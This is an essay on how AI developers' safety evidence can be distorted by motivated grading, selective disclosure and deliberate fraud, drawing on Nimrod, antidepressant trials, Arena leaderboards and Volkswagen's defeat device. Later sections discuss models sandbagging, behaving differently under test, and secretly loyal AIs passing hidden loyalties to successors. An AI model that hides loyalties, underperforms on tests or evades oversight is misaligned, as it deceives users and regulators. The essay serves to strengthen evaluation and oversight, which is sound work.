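Competitors could also agree to slow down, but competition law may prevent this. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share technology or agree on common aims, and a competition authority might object to any of these. Companies that jointly hold back better products can hurt their customers much as a price-fixing cartel does, and they could use safety as a pretext. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

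Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The objection is much weaker against a law. A company that completes four weeks of testing because a law requires it has made no agreement with its competitors, and neither has one that delays a model on its own judgement. The law could still hurt competition if only the largest developers could afford to comply, which is a reason to apply it only to the most capable models.

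## How do sincere developers reason their way to convenient conclusions?

A developer can run every planned test on the 100 hazardous tasks, count 26 successes, and still sincerely come to believe that the right number is 19. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Wanting a conclusion to be true changes how people look for and weigh evidence, usually without their noticing. They tend to accept a welcome result if one decent reason allows them to believe it, but to reject a dreaded one unless the evidence forces them to believe it, so a single decent doubt is enough.

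### Seven partial successes

The staff who strike out the seven successes know that the framework allows release if the model succeeds fewer than 20 times. In one of the seven, the model broke in with a password that someone had left in a test file. In another, it succeeded only on the second attempt. The team calls such cases partial successes and, since the framework has no such category, counts them as failures. The recount stops at 19 because nobody is unhappy with that result.

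Each of the seven decisions may be defensible, and an outsider who checked any one of them might agree with it. But nobody reread the 74 failures. Seven of those might be just as doubtful, for example because the model gave the right answer in the wrong format or ran out of time one step from the end. If so, and if a neutral grader would change half of the doubtful cases on each side, rereading everything would remove 3.5 successes on average and add 3.5, leaving the count at 26. Rereading only the successes, but fairly, would give 22.5. The team got 19 because it also settled every doubt the same way. So half of the error comes from rereading only the successes, and it would remain even if the team had judged the seven cases fairly.

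The recount also makes the team more confident, because it really did check its results twice.

### A motorcycle accident in Texas

Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock produced a similar effect in a 1993 experiment, which Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018) describe in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*. They randomly assigned 160 students to represent either an injured motorcyclist who was suing for $100,000 or the driver he was suing. Both sides read the same file. Before negotiating, each student predicted what a judge would award and was offered a small reward for accuracy. The motorcyclist's side predicted $38,953 on average and the driver's side $24,426. A real judge had read the file and awarded $30,560. The students had no obvious reason to exaggerate their predictions, so most of them probably believed what they wrote.

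Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case to test a remedy on 98 business students, who negotiated in pairs. They asked roughly half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case first. The two sides' predictions differed by an average of $4,676 in pairs that made the list and $21,783 in pairs that didn't. One of the 23 pairs that made the list failed to settle within half an hour, compared with nine of the 26 that didn't. In earlier work, the researchers had told people about the bias, but this had no effect. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

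The samples are small, and the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But professionals don't seem to be much better. Chao and colleagues cite a survey of 481 American litigators, each of whom named a minimum goal for a case that was heading to trial. The median lawyer put the chance of reaching that goal at 70%, but only 56% of the lawyers reached theirs. The lawyers were overconfident, but the survey can't show that taking a side caused this, since nobody assigned them to clients at random.

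Babcock and colleagues describe an older study that is closer to grading a test. Students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each university's students counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other university's students did.

### Starting from the conclusion

Someone writing a safety case is in much the same position as a student who has just learned which side to represent. They start with a conclusion, something like "the model is safe enough for this use", and then have to find arguments and evidence to support it. Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer whose papers include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), argues that this encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for signs that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety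 Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises two related complaints of hers, that companies often write the case once the system is finished, which adds to the pressure to show that it is safe, and that they often treat the case as paperwork.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230.

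Lack of time or money doesn't seem to explain it, since the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real evidence, which made the assumption easy to hold. But as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out, serious design flaws had lain dormant in the aircraft for decades, so the record could not show that they were absent.

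Haddon-Cave blamed "incompetence, complacency and cynicism" in the Nimrod case, and only the complacency clearly fits convenient reasoning. Incompetence fits the careless developer, and cynical box-ticking is closer to the pressured one.

Safety engineers disagree about how much the safety-case format contributes to confirmation bias. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson argued that a process set by the regulator avoids the bias, because a company that simply follows it doesn't choose what to report. In the same thread, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't plague the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among safety-case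 assessors.

These are the impressions of experienced people, but the bargaining experiments give a reason not to rely on them, because people have trouble seeing their own bias. Leveson's remedy is also incomplete, since the team in the example followed a fixed test and still went wrong when it interpreted the results. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case without confirmation bias.

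The defenders' main answer is that a good author searches for defeaters, meaning reasons why the argument might fail. In Hawkins's proposed method, the author drafts one level of the argument, then looks for defeaters and deals with them before drafting the next level. Independent reviewers examine the result. Some defeaters are evidence against the conclusion itself. For example, a second test run with 26 successes would count against the claim that the model solves fewer than 20 tasks. Others weaken the support for the conclusion. If a reader learns that the graders knew the limit when they struck out seven successes, the score of 19 might still be right, but the recount is no longer a good reason to believe it.

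This answer has some experimental support, since listing weaknesses helped the business students. However, the author who wants the conclusion also decides when a defeater has been answered.

### DeepMind's case under review

Google DeepMind listed several defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, in its scheming inability safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It called them important but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

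The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and had backgrounds in system safety, machine learning and AI governance. Some had never worked on a safety case before. Each read DeepMind's paper alone and noted concerns before the group discussed it, so that no one's opinion would sway the others. They then checked the argument step by step, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments for why the safety case might fail. Throughout, they followed Leveson's suggestion to try to show that the system was unsafe.

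The reviewers' strongest criticism was of the premise that a model needs the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. DeepMind based this partly on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause such harm. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model to employees. They cited as counterexamples the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures, in which a single faulty change got past ordinary controls without any stealth.

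CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital. DeepMind's paper never defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which was more than $1 billion for financial damage. Knight Capital lost less than half of that, while CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents and that oversight is better at catching sabotage, but a model could disguise sabotage as an accident.

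The reviewers also doubted that the tests could show what DeepMind needed them to show. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, the tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests overlapped. It was unclear whether the model would have more tools or memory once deployed than it had during the tests. DeepMind also relied on human oversight without describing it, although a model can produce more work than people can realistically check.

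One counter-case is that aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries require evidence about the organisation and how it works, as well as tests of the product. This applies to the recount in the example, because a reviewer who only looks at what the model did on 100 tasks won't learn that the graders reread 26 transcripts and left 74 alone.

The reviewers don't report that their work led to any change in the safety case. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. The reviewers write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis of how the model might cause harm.

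They don't accuse DeepMind of convenient reasoning either. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, which made their criticism possible. Convenient reasoning would produce a weakly supported premise that favours release, but a research paper never meant to justify a release decision could contain the same premise.

### Why a promise of honesty doesn't help

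If a regulator makes the team behind the 19 sign an honesty pledge, the team will sign in good faith, as a careless developer would. Testimony under oath and heavy penalties for lying also fail, because the team believes what it says. Interviewers who look for signs of deceit won't find any, and there may be no whistleblower, because nobody on the team thinks there is anything to report.

Penalizing a developer for being wrong, whatever it believed, might do more, because the team would then have a reason to fear a score that is too low. The bargaining students misjudged despite a reward for accuracy, but that reward was very small. A developer's penalty would have to be large enough to matter next to everything the developer stands to gain from a release.

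The regulator can also ask the team to sign a statement about what it did, which is much more useful here than a statement about what it believes. The team sincerely believes that the score is 19, but it couldn't sincerely sign "nobody changed a grade after seeing the total", because everyone remembers the recount. If asked about the recount, the team would probably explain the seven cases and hand over the transcripts, since it sees nothing wrong with what it did.

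### Fixed criteria, blind graders and a paid opponent

The easiest remedy is to settle the grading rules before the test. If the developer has written down that any working break-in counts, including one with a leftover password or on a second attempt, the team can't later invent a category of partial successes. Some rules will turn out to be wrong, so the developer should also decide in advance how to revise them. A grader that can't tell a real break-in from a cheat, as OpenAI's couldn't, needs fixing even after the results are in. The team should then apply the new rule to all 100 tasks and publish both scores, such as "26 under the original criteria, 19 after revision," so that readers know to ask about the difference.

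Fixed criteria don't help if the developer chose convenient ones. A team that expects a high score can pick harder tasks or a stricter definition of success, and believe it is only being rigorous. An outsider should therefore look at the criteria before the test begins.

Another remedy is to use graders who don't know the limit. The closest evidence comes from a 1995 version of the motorcycle experiment, whose design Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some students learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. The researchers expected students who already knew their side to read the file in its favour, and found that these students settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a substantially smaller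 effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighs competing explanations against each other, favoured no effect, though they still considered the replication a success. Blind grading probably helps, but by less than the early results suggested.

The limit is also hard to keep secret when the developer has published it in its framework. Even a grader who hasn't read it can guess that a developer would like a low score on a hacking test. Hiding what each transcript means for the release would be better. The developer could send an outside grader all 100 transcripts, mixed with transcripts from older models and without the original grades. The grader would then have no reason to be stricter with the 26 successes than with the 74 failures, and nobody would add up the total until every grade was final.

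The developer could also pay a second team to argue against it. An independent adviser is not enough, because an adviser can go along with what everyone already assumes, as the Nimrod case shows. The second team's job needs to be proving the first one wrong, though it may not be able to do that while the developer is paying it. The work should take less time than the three-month DeepMind review, because rereading 100 transcripts is far less work than taking apart a whole safety case.

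Paid opponents are also biased. In the example, they would argue that the seven doubtful cases among the 74 failures were all successes, for a total of 33, while the developer's team would still argue for 19. Somebody with no stake in the release would have to rule on the 14 disputed transcripts. If that person changed half of the grades on each side, the score would be 26.

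## How can a developer mislead by choosing what to disclose?

A developer can mislead readers without publishing anything false. For example, it could report that a model scored 19 on its own but leave out that the model scored 26 with an attacker's tools.

In theory, selective disclosure shouldn't mislead readers, because they can ask why a developer would leave a result out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, and that sellers who understand this will disclose everything.

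### Three developers and a silence

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can show or hide what he knows about a product but can't misreport it. The same reasoning applies to three developers whose models solve 6, 16 and 26 of the 100 tasks. Each has tested its model and can publish the score or say nothing. Readers know the three scores are equally common, but not which developer has which.

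If all three developers withhold their scores of 6, 16 and 26, where lower is better, readers can only assume the average, 16. The developer with 6 then looks worse than it is, so it publishes its score. Any developer still silent must have scored 16 or 26, so readers assume 21, and the developer with 16 publishes too. Only the developer with 26 is still silent, so readers can work out its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

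The argument works only if readers know there is a score to hide. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he acknowledges is extreme. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye relaxed this assumption by supposing that some firms have no information to disclose and can't prove that they have none.

Suppose that of every six developers, three never ran the test, and the other three have scores of 6, 16 and 26. The untested models would have the same mix of scores, averaging 16. If the developer with 26 stays silent, the four silent developers' models average (3 × 16 + 26) / 4 = 18.5. The developer with 16 still does better by publishing, but the one with 26 now gains from silence, because readers assume its model would score 18.5. If a regulator made everyone run the test, readers would again infer a score of 26 from silence.

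Readers may also fail to infer that undisclosed information is bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who expected trusting receivers withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Customers who read one system card a year get very little of the feedback that would make them more sceptical.

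Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one shown. This protects buyers who know how many facts exist. Milgrom suggested that others study buyers who don't know this. Readers of system cards are usually in that position, because they don't know how many times the developer ran a test.

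### Ten runs of one test

A developer can get a misleading score by repeating a test and publishing the lowest result. Suppose the model has a 26% chance of solving any hazardous task, and each run uses a fresh set of 100 tasks. The scores will average 26 but vary by luck. A single run has a 6.6% chance of scoring below 20, according to the binomial distribution.

The chance that a run scores 20 or more is therefore 0.934, and the chance that all ten do is 0.934 raised to the tenth power, or 0.51. So the developer has a 49% chance of getting at least one score below 20, which it can publish. The average lowest score is the sum, over every whole number k from 0 upwards, of the chance that all ten runs score above k. Each of those chances is the chance for one run raised to the tenth power, and the sum is 19.4.

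| Runs | Chance that at least one falls below 20 | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 26.0 |
| 5 | 29% | 21.0 |
| 10 | 49% | 19.4 |
| 20 | 74% | 18.1 |

Real repetitions are rarely independent. If the developer reuses the same 100 tasks, or tests slightly different versions of one model, the scores move together and the lowest is less extreme. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate the effect on rankings of AI models in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Under their illustrative assumptions, 27 related versions give a developer as much room for selection as 5 to 19 independent ones. The table therefore probably overstates what a developer could gain from a given number of runs, though the developer could do more runs.

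Yang and Chen calculate how many versions a developer could have tested in secret before the published result stops being convincing, rather than guessing how many it did test. The same calculation is useful for a safety test, where hidden runs are a much greater concern if the score is just under the limit. A score of 19 stops being convincing after a handful of hidden runs. A score of 10 stays convincing after far more, because a model with a true rate of 26% would score 10 or lower only about once in 17,000 runs.

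If the developer published all ten scores, readers would learn more than from any single run. The scores would average about 26, with a standard error of only 1.4.

### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

To measure selective disclosure, researchers need a complete list of the results that someone could have published. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for new drugs, because a company seeking approval must submit all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The trials had 12,564 patients. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the results:

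| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA judged that 51% of all the trials, including unpublished ones, had succeeded. The published trials also made the drugs' effect look 32% larger than it did in the FDA's data.

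Most of the distortion came from leaving trials out, but the 11 negative trials that looked positive in print show a subtler technique. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined an enlarged set of 105 trials and found ten negative ones that journal articles had presented as positive. The articles had omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main measure of success with a secondary one. Readers could not have discovered this without the FDA's reviews. A developer does much the same if it plans the run with an attacker's tools as its main test but then presents the bare-model run instead.

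In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Journals published all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%) with results that agreed with the FDA's verdict. For negative trials of the older drugs, they reported a figure of 11%. Journals overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, half the 0.10 for the older drugs.

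In between, journals began requiring researchers to register trials in 2005, and Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring them to report results. These rules may have caused the improvement, but the evidence doesn't prove it. The sample is small, and the newer trials were about three times as large, which may have made them harder to hide.

One of the newer drugs, vilazodone, had seven trials. Five failed, and journals published only the two that succeeded. Turner and colleagues found the failures in the FDA's files, and they list public registry numbers only for the successes.

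### Twenty-seven private models

Selective disclosure has been measured in AI too, though in a ranking of popularity, not safety. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models publicly by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions privately and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March.

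Singh and colleagues couldn't see how the private versions scored, so they estimated the benefit with a simulation, which is the weaker part of the evidence. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the size of the gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

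They also experimented on the live site by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the error ranges of the two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who is allowed to publish the higher score benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

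Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. LMArena (2026), as the operator was then called, sells evaluations to AI developers, including some that it ranks.

Arena also argued that helping developers find their best model is good, and that it publishes only the score of the model they release. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this misses the main point, because developers could still test dozens of models and withhold the scores of those that did worse. The model they released was also not always the one tested. Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for the ranking, and the ordinary version did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

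Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena did neither, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private versions and sends their results only to the developer. But Arena now marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in, and it publishes a list of the models it has retired. Since LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), it has also added a rule for models it ranks shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the ranked and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

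New votes remove the luck from the score because people cast them after the developer has made its choice. Repeating the test does the same for the ten runs, since an outsider who tests the released model once will probably get a score near 26, whichever run the developer published. But repeating the test doesn't reveal a missing condition, and an outsider who reruns the bare model will get 19 again.

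### Late and missing system cards

Nothing like the FDA's files exists for system cards, so outsiders can spot a missing document much more easily than a missing result. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in late August.

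None of these cases proves that a developer was hiding something. A team short of time also publishes late, and OpenAI gave a reason that readers could dispute. But while a card is missing, readers can't tell whether the developer has bad results, unfinished results or none, so they can't safely treat its silence as bad news. People also used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for weeks before they could read the safety evidence.

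A card published on time can still leave out what readers need to interpret it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test. For example, if a card reports a score of 19 out of 100 without mentioning tools, readers can't tell whether the developer also ran the test with tools. California now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and critics have already alleged breaches.

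A company may never publish a card for a model it uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

### Secrecy with a good reason

Some omissions protect the public. A list of the hazardous tasks a model solved, with its solutions, could help someone attack a power grid, but the number of tasks it solved would help far less. A developer with a real security concern can therefore usually withhold the solutions and still publish the score, the number of runs and the general conditions.

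Commercial secrecy is harder to judge, because the prompts and tools that raised the score from 19 to 26 may be valuable to competitors, and a developer might want to keep them private even if the result had been flattering. But if the developer reports tool-assisted scores on coding tests, where a high score attracts customers, and only bare-model scores on hazard tests, where a high score could block a release, then trade secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission.

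It also matters when the developer decided what to withhold, and whether it told readers that something was missing. A rule written before the test, such as "we never publish solutions to hacking tasks", can't depend on the result. If a card says "we have withheld one run for security reasons", a regulator can at least ask for that run.

The most convincing sign that a developer has an honest reason for withholding material is that it has shown the material to someone independent. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive information on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor can then publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the company's board or, in some cases, a regulator. A developer that refuses even this may still have an honest reason, such as a fear of leaks, but it can no longer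 claim that its only alternative to secrecy was full publication.

### Why a ban on false statements misses it

A ban on false statements still allows selective disclosure. Milgrom's salesman can't misreport, and Milgrom suggests truth-in-advertising laws as one reason, but the salesman still picks the most favourable facts when the buyer has time for only a few. Similarly, a developer that publishes only the lowest-scoring of ten runs can truthfully swear that the model solved 19 tasks in that run.

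Lawmakers can also ban misleading statements, which comes closer to covering selective disclosure. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a central rule against misleading investors covers half-truths but not pure omissions. By that standard, a card that gives the hacking score of 19 and hides the 26 might be an illegal half-truth, while a card with no hacking score would be a pure omission, so the developer that disclosed less would face less legal risk.

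Enforcing even a broad ban on misleading readers requires someone who knows about the undisclosed test runs. The regulator has no false statement to investigate, and repeating the test may not reveal the missing result if it came from tools that only the developer has.

### A register of every run

A register would give readers the information they lack. The developer would record the model version, tasks, tools and measure of success before each run, and add the result afterwards. Readers could then see that the 19 came from one of ten runs, or that a run with an attacker's tools has no published score. They could again treat a missing score as a bad sign, because they would know that a result exists.

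The measure of success has to be in the register from the start, or developers could swap measures as the antidepressant researchers did. Naming in advance the run that counts for the release decision would also help. The developer could still do nine practice runs, but its chance of a lucky pass would fall from 49% to 7%.

A regulator or auditor could hold the full register while the public sees only the number of runs and their scores. If the public sees nothing, the register protects only the regulator from being misled. For example, the FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials, but doctors who relied on the journals did not.

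The main objection to registering every test is that developers run tests constantly, many of them broken or exploratory, so a full register would take a lot of work to keep and be hard to read. Software could reduce the work by recording most runs automatically. A rule could also exclude runs that crashed, but it would have to define a crash before anyone saw the score, since otherwise developers could exclude bad results by calling them crashes.

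Developers could also keep runs off the register. A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves hundreds of patients and many doctors, while one employee can run 100 tasks on a company's own computers. But a developer that leaves out nine runs and signs the register as complete has gone from choosing among true results to lying about them, and the law can punish that false statement.

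## What changes when a developer intends to deceive or to cause harm?

A malicious developer may sign a false register or build harmful behaviour into a model. A company might do this to sell a product, or a company or state might do it to control what the model does once people rely on it. A single employee might also do it without colleagues knowing.

A company that fabricates evidence about a product deceives its regulator and customers, and often its investors, to gain sales or a few months' lead on a competitor. The danger is a by-product, and the company would happily sell a safe model if safety cost nothing.

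A company or state that builds a hidden objective into a model deceives everyone who uses it, possibly including governments. The developer gains influence over what those users do with the model, such as the code they write or the advice they follow. The score on the 100 hazardous tasks might still be true, because the tasks measure what the model can do. A model that really solves only 19 of them can still serve somebody other than its users.

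*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign state as motives for malicious insiders. Such an insider deceives their employer first. The company then passes the deception on in good faith, and its executives would sincerely say that the model is sound. In this case, the trustworthiness grade should describe the insider rather than the company. The company may have been careless about security, but it wants to find the culprit and has good reason to open its records to an investigator.

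### An invented score and a substituted model

Suppose the developer never runs the 100 tasks, and a manager types 19 into the system card because the limit is 20. An outsider who runs the tasks on the model will probably get about 26. An auditor can also ask for the transcripts, which don't exist. The developer could invent those too, but 100 consistent transcripts are much harder to make up than one number.

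Now suppose the developer allows a test but gives the examiner a weaker version of the model than the one it sells. The examiner's own test returns 19. The transcripts are genuine and the grading is fair, but the report describes a model that no customer uses. A careless developer can also supply the wrong version by accident, as in the earlier example of the version tested in March, but it would correct the error once somebody pointed it out.

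To catch the substitution, an examiner has to test the model that customers use. An ordinary account gives access to that model only with its filters on, so the examiner has to ask the developer to remove them and then trust that the developer did so on the same model. One proposed way to avoid relying on that trust is attestation, which uses hardware or cryptography to prove that a stated computation ran on stated inputs.

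### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Car regulators have already dealt with a manufacturer whose cars behaved differently when tested. The official US emissions test took place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory, and followed a published schedule of speeds. The test was based on the assumption that a car that was clean on the rollers would be about as clean on the road.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants. They concluded that they couldn't meet the limits and still attract enough buyers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognised the published emissions test and switched the car into a low-emission mode. On the road the software cut back the emission controls, and the cars emitted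 up to 40 times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 such cars from model years 2009 to 2016.

The researchers who exposed this were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use diesel cars sold in the US to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*. In spring 2013 the team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them around California. A state laboratory also put the two Volkswagens through the official test. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

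| Car | Official test (limit 0.044 g/km) | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | No laboratory result | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly routes |

The Passat also averaged six times the limit on a mostly highway trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

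These figures did not prove fraud. The BMW also exceeded the limit on hills, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. But the gap between the laboratory and road results was too large to ignore, and the regulators asked Volkswagen to explain it.

Volkswagen stalled regulators for more than 18 months. As their questions became more specific, employees supplied test results and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. In 2014 the company also made its software better at recognising a test and installed the new version in existing cars, telling regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions. After California's regulator, CARB, and the EPA demanded an explanation, Volkswagen's engineers admitted the truth to CARB on September 3, 2015, according to the agency's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

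Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Earlier US settlements had come to $15.7 billion. By May 2025 the company had paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation, according to Euronews (2025). That month a German court convicted four former managers and sentenced two of them to prison, one for four and a half years, DW reported. They could still appeal. Carder and colleagues note that Volkswagen also paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a US case over defeat devices, the legal term for equipment that disables emission controls, in four of its models.

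A $69,000 study was able to set off the Volkswagen emissions scandal because the researchers could get the cars and drive them without the company's help. AI developers mostly run their best models on their own computers, so outsiders have no equivalent way to test them independently.

Carder and colleagues suggested surprise test cycles, or cycles that regulators periodically refresh. For the 100 hazardous tasks, that would mean a new set the developer hasn't seen. New tasks would help if the developer had trained the model to fail particular ones, but not if it had substituted a different model.

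### When the developer's records stop counting

The ICCT (2015) wrote that Volkswagen's device went beyond exploiting legal loopholes and broke the law. Malice also differs from the other four grades in how it affects the evidence. In those four, an auditor with enough access can find the evidence. The careless developer has logs of the crashed tool, the pressured developer has the original test plan, the convenient reasoners have the transcripts they regraded, and the selective discloser has the run that scored 26.

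A malicious developer may have written its records to mislead the auditor, or destroyed the real ones. Volkswagen's convictions include obstruction of justice for destroying documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

Suppose a regulator thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that a developer is honest, and the developer hands over a detailed log showing 19 successes. If a dishonest developer would have been just as likely to hand over such a log, the odds are still 9 to 1. This follows from Bayes' theorem, however long the log is. Evidence raises the odds of honesty only if a dishonest developer would have had more trouble producing it.

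In practice, a deceiver usually has some trouble, because invented records can contradict each other and often require accomplices who might talk. Asking for the records is still worthwhile, because a false one may later conflict with something the developer couldn't control, as Volkswagen's laboratory results did with measurements taken on the road. But records that come only from the developer can't show that it didn't fabricate them.

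Malicious developers also adapt to checks. If a regulator's check has caught nine out of ten errors caused by crashed tools, it will probably go on doing so, because those errors don't change in response to the check. But a deceiver finds out what the check looks for and prepares for it, so the check's record against honest mistakes, or even against earlier frauds, is a poor guide to how well it will work next time.

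Auditors can't yet offer much reassurance that a developer isn't being deceptive. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company. They wrote in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible and that the best current practice reached only the lowest.

### Secret loyalties

The most serious form of malice discussed in recent work is creating a secretly loyal AI. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) defines this as an AI that advances the interests of one person or group, its "principal", while concealing this from others with a legitimate role, including the developer. Banerjee worries that a small group could use such a model to concentrate power and, in the extreme case, stage a coup.

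The argument rests on the expectation that AI will soon do most knowledge work in companies and governments. Whoever has a model's loyalty would then have a hidden helper in all of them at once. Banerjee is most concerned about states and the leaders of AI companies. These leaders have direct access to training, can bypass monitoring, and would be among the last people at their companies to lose their jobs to AI. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. They cite Volkswagen, the blood-testing company Theranos, and the energy company Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous.

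Banerjee expects the danger to become serious once AI can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors. METR's estimate for Anthropic describes a large acceleration of this research, though not full automation.

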